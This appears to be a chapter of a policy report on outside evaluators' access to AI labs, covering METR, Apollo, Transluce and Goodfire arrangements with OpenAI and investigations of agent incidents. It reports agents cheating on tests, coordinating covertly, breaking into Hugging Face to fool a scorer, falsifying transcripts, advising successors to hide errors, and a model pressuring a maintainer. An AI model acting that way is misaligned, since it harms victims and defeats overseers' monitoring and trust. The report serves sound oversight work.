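Suppose an evaluator finds that an early version of a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and OpenAI fixes the problem and releases a safer version. The early version is still unreleased, so the evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to publish the finding. The evaluator would also need permission if OpenAI decided that the model was too dangerous to release at all. OpenAI therefore has the most control over findings about models that the public cannot test.

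Another extract ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets. By then, several newer models will probably have replaced the one the evaluator tested. The evaluator can disclose information if a court orders it to, but must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. OpenAI calls these extracts illustrative, so individual contracts may be stricter or looser.

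### The right to block a conclusion

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR API access to the finished model and a "railfree" version, and let it read their chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its written answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

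METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This was difficult because the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

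METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted the cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours, which is beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, when it counted the cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

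METR's conclusion about risk depended in part on what OpenAI chose to show it. METR explains in a footnote that OpenAI had the legal right to block such conclusions if they relied on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

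There is no sign that OpenAI abused its power here, and METR's openness lets readers judge the arrangement for themselves. But a company that blocked a conclusion could probably block the explanation too, since the contract terms may be confidential. The public mostly sees cases the company approved, so a record of friendly reviews is weak evidence of how developers treat unwelcome findings.

OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported them. But it also pointed out that fewer such incidents in a later model could mean either that the model had improved or that it had learned to evade the company's monitoring. An evaluator could not tell which by testing through an API, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

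### Four companies in one report

METR had wider access for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how their staff used AI agents.

The report was about "rogue deployments", in which a set of AI agents runs inside a company without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

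METR reached this conclusion by asking three questions.

1. **What could the agents do?** They could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
2. **Would they attempt something harmful?** On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.
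3. **Would the company's safeguards stop them?** Monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

The evidence for these answers was uneven. METR measured the agents' abilities itself, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. For the second question, it used public reports, its own tests, and incidents the companies reported to it privately, but it could not count the incidents they missed or left out. For the third, it relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so without admitting it, the reasoning might be less reliable than it appeared.

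A METR researcher worked inside only one of the four companies, Anthropic, during the three-week pilot in March. The evidence about safeguards at the other three depended more on what those companies told METR. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the report as a whole seems to provide between limited and moderate assurance.

Even so, this is a better model for outside evaluation than a test before each release. METR could study the systems staff were already using, and an evaluator can repeat such a review regularly without delaying a launch. METR also says the access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

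### The September pledges

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to review its internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on company devices that never left the building.

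OpenAI received a 61-page report in August, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own authority, although they had done so in some earlier evaluations. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they have not verified this.

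The break-in increased public pressure for outside oversight. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same on 12 September. Apollo Research also called for employee-level access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

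OpenAI also promised the US government that it would accept independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The commitment OpenAI describes is weaker than Altman's, because an evaluator could assess a safety filter from outside in a few weeks without reading any internal documents.

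The phrase "employee-level access" is vague, since few employees of a large company can see everything. An engineer may be able to read the training code but not the minutes of board meetings. METR gave a more useful definition in an October proposal. It wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. This is similar to GovAI's proposal for embedded assessments.

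One reason for developers to hesitate was their concern, which Reuters reported in October, that evaluators who worked inside one company could later take its secrets to a rival.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table is based on the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's descriptions of their work.

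| Assessor | Task | Material | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and flagged behaviour | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run |
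| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

#### Apollo Research

Apollo's is the largest of the assessments with a published length. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or on its successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

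- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- No model attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, that reasoning would be detectable.

To check the first claim, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets. It will also see results from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. These results include the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. Apollo can also query checkpoints saved during training. This is much of what Apollo asked for when it proposed training-run assessments.

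UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI had already published a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Apollo could investigate whether the training had encouraged this by comparing the rewards from before and after it began.

The third claim is nearly the same as the claim in the earlier example about internal use, which no level of access could fully support. Limiting the assessment to particular models and periods makes the claim easier to check but also lets the two sides exclude awkward cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started in a test environment, so OpenAI might not count the break-in as internal use. Readers will need to know exactly which models, dates and kinds of behaviour Apollo examined.

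OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. The intellectual property exception is very broad, since a developer could describe almost any record of how it trains a model as intellectual property. Apollo would find it hard to show that a refusal had another motive.

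Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who worries that the company is hiding a problem therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already authorised that person.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in a company attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs, but if the logs don't cover that week, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

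This rule has a legitimate purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But the public would probably not know whether OpenAI had declined to confirm a minor detail or a week without monitoring.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR and Redwood did not have this freedom in the summer, so OpenAI's terms improved within a few months.

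#### METR

METR plans two assessments of OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR and OpenAI agree on the access, resources and security arrangements, and within those limits METR sets its own priorities and designs the searches and experiments. The second will test OpenAI's monitoring again, under a preliminary agreement.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. OpenAI's description of METR's access to the run mentions samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, but not the training code or simulation tools that METR wanted.

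Suppose the transcripts show that the model started cheating on coding tasks halfway through the run. METR could test checkpoints from before and after the change and theorize about which rewards caused it. To confirm the theory, METR might want to repeat part of the training without those rewards, which would require the code and a lot of computing power. With samples alone, METR could report that the model had cheated but might have to guess why.

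An assessment that examines only the largest run would miss misbehaviour in a smaller one, even if staff used the resulting model every day. The largest run is still a reasonable place to start, since it may well produce the most capable model.

#### Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read the models' raw reasoning. They will also be able to use some of their own tools and tests.

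Transluce's job is to check whether OpenAI's tests work, a check that access schemes often lack. If the company's test for deception has a flaw, every reassuring result from it is doubtful. A few weeks spent checking the test could therefore be more useful than the same time spent evaluating one model.

OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This is one of the best terms in the four agreements because it will make any refusal of a reasonable request public.

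Transluce controls the content of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed half the cases of deception by an unreleased model, it could not tell the public unless the same problem appeared in a released one. This gap is serious because the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face incident both concerned what models do inside the company.

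The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read the findings that the public can't. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee, or directly to the committee. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. An outside arbitrator would be more convincing, especially in a dispute over publishing something that would embarrass the board.

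Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire's agreement is the vaguest. Its researchers will use the company's own software to examine models during training and help correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of it.

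This could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit. Someone who helps fix a model during training is poorly placed to judge later whether the training went well. Counting three independent assessments and one technical collaboration would be clearer.

### The dispute over the terms

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized the assessors' access as very narrow and said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. In her view, employees matter because they tell outsiders what they are missing.

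Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. Such messages show what people thought at the time, before they knew anyone would ask. In the copyright case, some of the most revealing evidence came from internal messages that OpenAI had to hand over. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor needs access to internal messages about safety to reach high assurance, so OpenAI's assessors could not reach that level even if everything else went well.

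Giving assessors access to all of OpenAI's Slack would expose a lot of private and irrelevant conversation, which is a fair reason to refuse it. OpenAI could instead let them search the channels where staff discuss monitoring and safety incidents. The assessors would need to choose the search terms themselves and have some way to check that the results were complete.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, criticised the company for giving each assessor different terms. Some variation is sensible, because reviewing a set of tests requires different material from studying a training run. There is less reason for the assessors' rights to differ. If every assessor had the same right to disclose a refusal, describe a redaction and appeal a decision, readers could more easily compare their reports.

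OpenAI replied to NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, defended the access as deep, saying it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

OpenAI is right that the practice is new, and a short pilot is a sensible way to find out what works. But some standards do exist, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its working conditions. The lack of a standard for embedded evaluations also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave assessors less than Altman had promised two months earlier.

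In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he thinks the company chose credible partners. He thinks the agreements plausibly meet OpenAI's commitment under the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge, which he reads as a sign that the company may be backing away from the pledge.

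The pledge was a public statement and not a contract, so evaluators probably cannot enforce it. The November agreements contain more specific promises, and outsiders will be able to check some of them against what OpenAI does.

The first complaint appeared on 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report could easily mislead people, because "Apollo found no attempts at subversion" sounds equally reassuring whether Apollo saw nearly all the evidence or very little of it. Apollo has the right to explain its limits in the report, but this will help only if people read the explanation.

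### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with credits for using its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

That safeguard is important, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A developer that can choose a different evaluator next time has influence over the current one, even if the fee doesn't depend on a good result. The plants in Gujarat had the same influence over the auditors they hired.

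Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR has received access and tokens (free use of models) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and donors also support it. Free tokens matter because evaluators now use AI agents to run tests and read transcripts, which can be expensive. An evaluator that refuses cash may still find it hard to work without this help.

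Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might one day sell to it.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer for access. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments that Apollo has contributed to developers' reports on new models since August 2024. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on several research projects, including a test of training methods meant to prevent scheming. Apollo is therefore well qualified to assess OpenAI's training, but it will be judging a programme it has helped to study and improve. A reviewer with no history at OpenAI could check Apollo's conclusions.

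The simplest improvement would be a common fund like the one in Gujarat, though it would have to cover computing costs as well as salaries. The fund would do little to reduce evaluators' dependence on companies for access unless an outside body also assigned evaluators to companies.

### Access at other developers

Anthropic has continued to give METR access to its systems since the pilot in March. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it published its assessment in November. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. This is some evidence that voluntary access can lead to findings that are unwelcome to the whole industry.

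Evaluators can also decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo did in February 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The public learns less from a refusal than from a full report, but a refusal stops a developer from presenting a brief test as an endorsement.

Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report. Meta also let Apollo test its model Muse Spark, which recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better then than at other times, so records of how Meta's staff use Muse Spark would be a useful check on Apollo's results.

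xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is missing from Apollo's list of assessments and from METR's list of partners for its risk assessments. Under a voluntary system, a developer can simply choose not to take part.

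## Outside investigation of AI incidents

Under a voluntary system, a developer also decides whether outsiders may investigate after one of its models does something harmful. Such incidents are no longer rare. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

An investigator has an advantage over an ordinary evaluator because the misbehaviour has already happened and left records, but the developer usually holds most of them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, examine some of its records of the incident. Their work was separate from the review of OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood carried out that summer.

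### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had turned a system for downloading software into a message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they used the board to work out how to cheat. Within hours they could generate the right answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they set out to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, and broke into parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced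 a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and made this public on 21 July.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI agreed the terms with METR and Redwood on 29 July:

- Time: two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI later invited the team back twice, which made six days in all.
- Period: 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI set these dates.
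- Evidence: copies of the agents' messages and transcripts, which OpenAI supplied. The team could ask for more but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.
- Models: free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents involved. The team could not run the internal research model that powered the rest. OpenAI had locked that model away after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.
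- People: conversations with OpenAI researchers. The team spoke to nine in some depth.
- Money: no fee. The team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.
- Publication: the team could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had encouraged the misbehaviour.

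OpenAI asked for the last question, about how the test, which others had designed, had contributed to the cheating. It was worth asking because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and the impossible tasks drove much of the cheating. But the agreement prevented the investigators from reporting on how OpenAI's own training had contributed.

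Other excluded subjects were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. The dates covered also left out much of the agents' activity. The agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and on 19 July they took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI's redaction right was broad, but it came with a useful safeguard. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, readers would still have learned from the statement that one existed.

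Some of the redactions still make the report harder to check. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

### How the findings changed with the data

A transcript here is the record of one agent's actions and reasoning, often millions of words long. The investigators' understanding depended heavily on which transcripts OpenAI gave them.

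| Visit | Material | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later, about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence, since the full set of entries arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
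| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had | The order of events, who organised the work, and that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. During the second visit, the team tested how much this selection missed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

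The investigators had spent four days on site by then, and most of the evidence about the attack was still missing. They had asked OpenAI for a broader set of data on 3 August but said they could publish without it if they explained the gap. OpenAI at first chose that option because collecting the data would take too long. After the investigators submitted a second draft describing the gap, OpenAI produced the broader set and invited them back.

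The investigators' right to state a limitation may therefore have been more useful than it seemed. OpenAI had to either supply the data or let the public read that the investigators had seen only a minority of the attack. But the team had no right to a third visit, and a company that cared less about its reputation could have accepted the caveat rather than supply the data.

From the new transcripts, the team learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was the name of an agent that had assigned hundreds of tasks to other agents. The team had thought it was a stage of some project. During the third visit, they also discovered that agents had tampered with their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended after two visits, the public report would have treated falsified records as genuine.

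### Checking that the data was complete

OpenAI selected the final set using a simple search for transcripts that mentioned the message board. This was better than the first method because the investigators knew exactly which transcripts it would pick out. They still wanted to confirm that the set was nearly complete.

They drew a new sample of 100 messages from the dates of the attack and had an AI agent search every transcript for the author of each one. It found the exact action behind each of 93 messages. For six others, it found only the agent that sent the message or an agent whose automated script had probably sent it. It could not trace the remaining message.

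Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample roughly supports this. If agents outside the set had posted 5% of the messages, there would be only about a 4% chance that a sample of 100 would include at most one message that the team couldn't trace. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, the team estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

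This kind of check takes little work, and auditors could use it widely. It works whenever an event leaves traces in two places, such as a message on the board and an entry in the sender's transcript. For example, an auditor who receives a developer's incident log could pick 100 alerts from the monitoring system and see how many appear in the log.

The check could miss an agent that joined the attack but communicated only by other means, because both the sample and the final search started from the message board. The investigators found some communication elsewhere, including through files on outside services, though they think it was a small minority. The copy of the board also came from OpenAI, which made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw no sign that agents had done so but could not rule it out.

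The investigators relied almost entirely on what OpenAI told them about the weeks before 7 July. They saw a single transcript from that time, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps. OpenAI also told them it had erased the earlier message board when it switched to a new copy of the software on 6 July. But OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it took the old system offline and preserved its storage. The earlier messages may therefore still exist, and investigators with a wider scope could ask for them.

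### Records that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases the team already knew about.

All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people. They discussed the experiments openly in their written reasoning, which they made no apparent effort to disguise. More thorough falsification might leave no evidence, but the investigators thought it unlikely that this had happened, because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill.

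A developer's records may be false even if it hands them over honestly. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators found no reason to doubt this, but the company could not have confirmed that every entry was accurate. The best protection is to store a second record where the agents cannot access it and compare the two.

### Using AI to investigate AI

The three investigators had more material than they could read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages.

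The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

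The team checked what they could by hand but had to defer to the AI on much of the rest. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, and did not have time to read much of the analysis from some searches.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. As critics have pointed out, the method would fail if the model wanted to protect other copies of itself. A model from another company could have repeated part of the analysis as a check. OpenAI might have refused to send its raw transcripts to a rival, but the team could have avoided that problem by running an open model on OpenAI's computers.

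### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigation was published. OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work, but the investigators had not seen its report beforehand, and checking it was outside the scope of their investigation.

The two documents cover different ground. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out, OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and the messages they sent one another. The investigators quoted many of those messages. But they dealt only briefly with the period before the attack. OpenAI covered it in more detail, and its account contains some of the most damaging facts about the company:

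- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it was not allowed to have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over the software system at administrator level. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

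OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these signals, and it concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Its account includes what staff decided in June, but not why they decided it or whether anyone objected. To find out, an investigator would need to read the alerts and staff messages about them, and interview the people on call. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its role differed from that of an investigator who reports to the public.

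The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that the agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, outside investigators with access to the agents' raw reasoning, found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to deceive the scorer. This motive is more worrying because an agent that studies the scorer is trying to defeat the people or systems that check its work, rather than just cheating on a test by looking for answers.

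A smaller discrepancy concerns the credentials an agent found on 10 July. The investigators mention two that worked, and OpenAI counts 14. Both figures could be right, but readers cannot reconcile them.

Forlini notes that Hugging Face's own analysis, published on 29 July, included lines of code and data from its systems. The investigators used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details and found that it matched the transcripts on when the agents lost access. A victim's records are especially useful in such an investigation because the developer does not control them, but they show only what reached the victim, not what happened inside OpenAI.

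### Was it independent?

Critics online welcomed the report but objected to the terms. Some thought three people and six days were far too little for an attack of this size. Others asked why OpenAI had excluded the takeover of its own infrastructure, which seemed at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also lacked access to the main model, so they could not run experiments, such as replaying a scene with one detail changed to see whether the agent would still attack.

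The most serious objection was that OpenAI controlled too much for the work to be called independent. It chose the dates, supplied the data and computing power, and could edit out anything non-public. It would also decide whether to invite the same people again. On this view, the company gained good publicity from an independent investigation without submitting to one. Some critics contrasted this arrangement with transport accident investigations, in which a public body sets the scope and can demand evidence.

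In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places, but they stand by their conclusions.

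In their defence, they argue that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders while the company is still investigating, and they call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI's staff answered questions during a busy period. The company also gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised their computing limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

The report is good evidence of the agents' actions and reasoning between 8 and 13 July, because the investigators tested their data, published its weaknesses, and reached conclusions that OpenAI had little reason to welcome. It provides hardly any evidence of how well OpenAI trained, contained and monitored its models, because the terms of the investigation excluded those subjects.

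The team was right to continue after learning that the trouble had begun before the period they could study, though one critic thought they should have withdrawn. If they had, the public would have lost its best source on the agents' motives and the falsified records, and OpenAI could still have published its own account. But calling the investigation a "precedent" is risky, because another developer could now offer the same narrow terms and describe them as normal practice. A better standard to copy would be the fuller investigation METR had outlined earlier, which would also examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

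### Anthropic's assessments of its own incidents

Anthropic both held and judged the evidence when it examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, which had not yet begun to investigate, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

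Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it believed the internet was simulated. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

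Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments that the Hugging Face investigators could not run. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic restarted the model at various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Hints that the target was real made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is a strong argument for giving investigators the model as well as its transcripts, because a transcript can't show what would have changed the outcome.

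The company also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness when it analysed the Hugging Face transcripts. An AI reviewer that reads only a model's own account can accept it too readily, so it should also see the model's actions without the explanation.

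Anthropic's criticisms of itself are fairly credible, since it had little to gain from them. Outsiders have more reason to check its reassurances, such as its claims that Claude never tried to hide evidence and that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The company released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its interpretation of that incident. For the rest, it signed an agreement with METR that was much broader than OpenAI's. The agreement gave METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and the ability to talk to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information.

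### The UK institute's inquiry

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. Because the institute ran the test itself, it did not need to ask the model's developer for the records.

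The institute could also repeat the scenario. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make the model attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

UK AISI, a public body with its own records and a working copy of the scenario, was in a far stronger position to investigate than three outsiders invited into OpenAI. But it was also investigating an accident in its own test, and it had an interest in how people divided the blame between the model and the set-up. Anthropic's assessment of the same incident helps because the two organizations had different reasons to be lenient. Anthropic did not play down the model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting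 incident* (2026).

### The Medicare breach

Outsiders can investigate an incident only if they know about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

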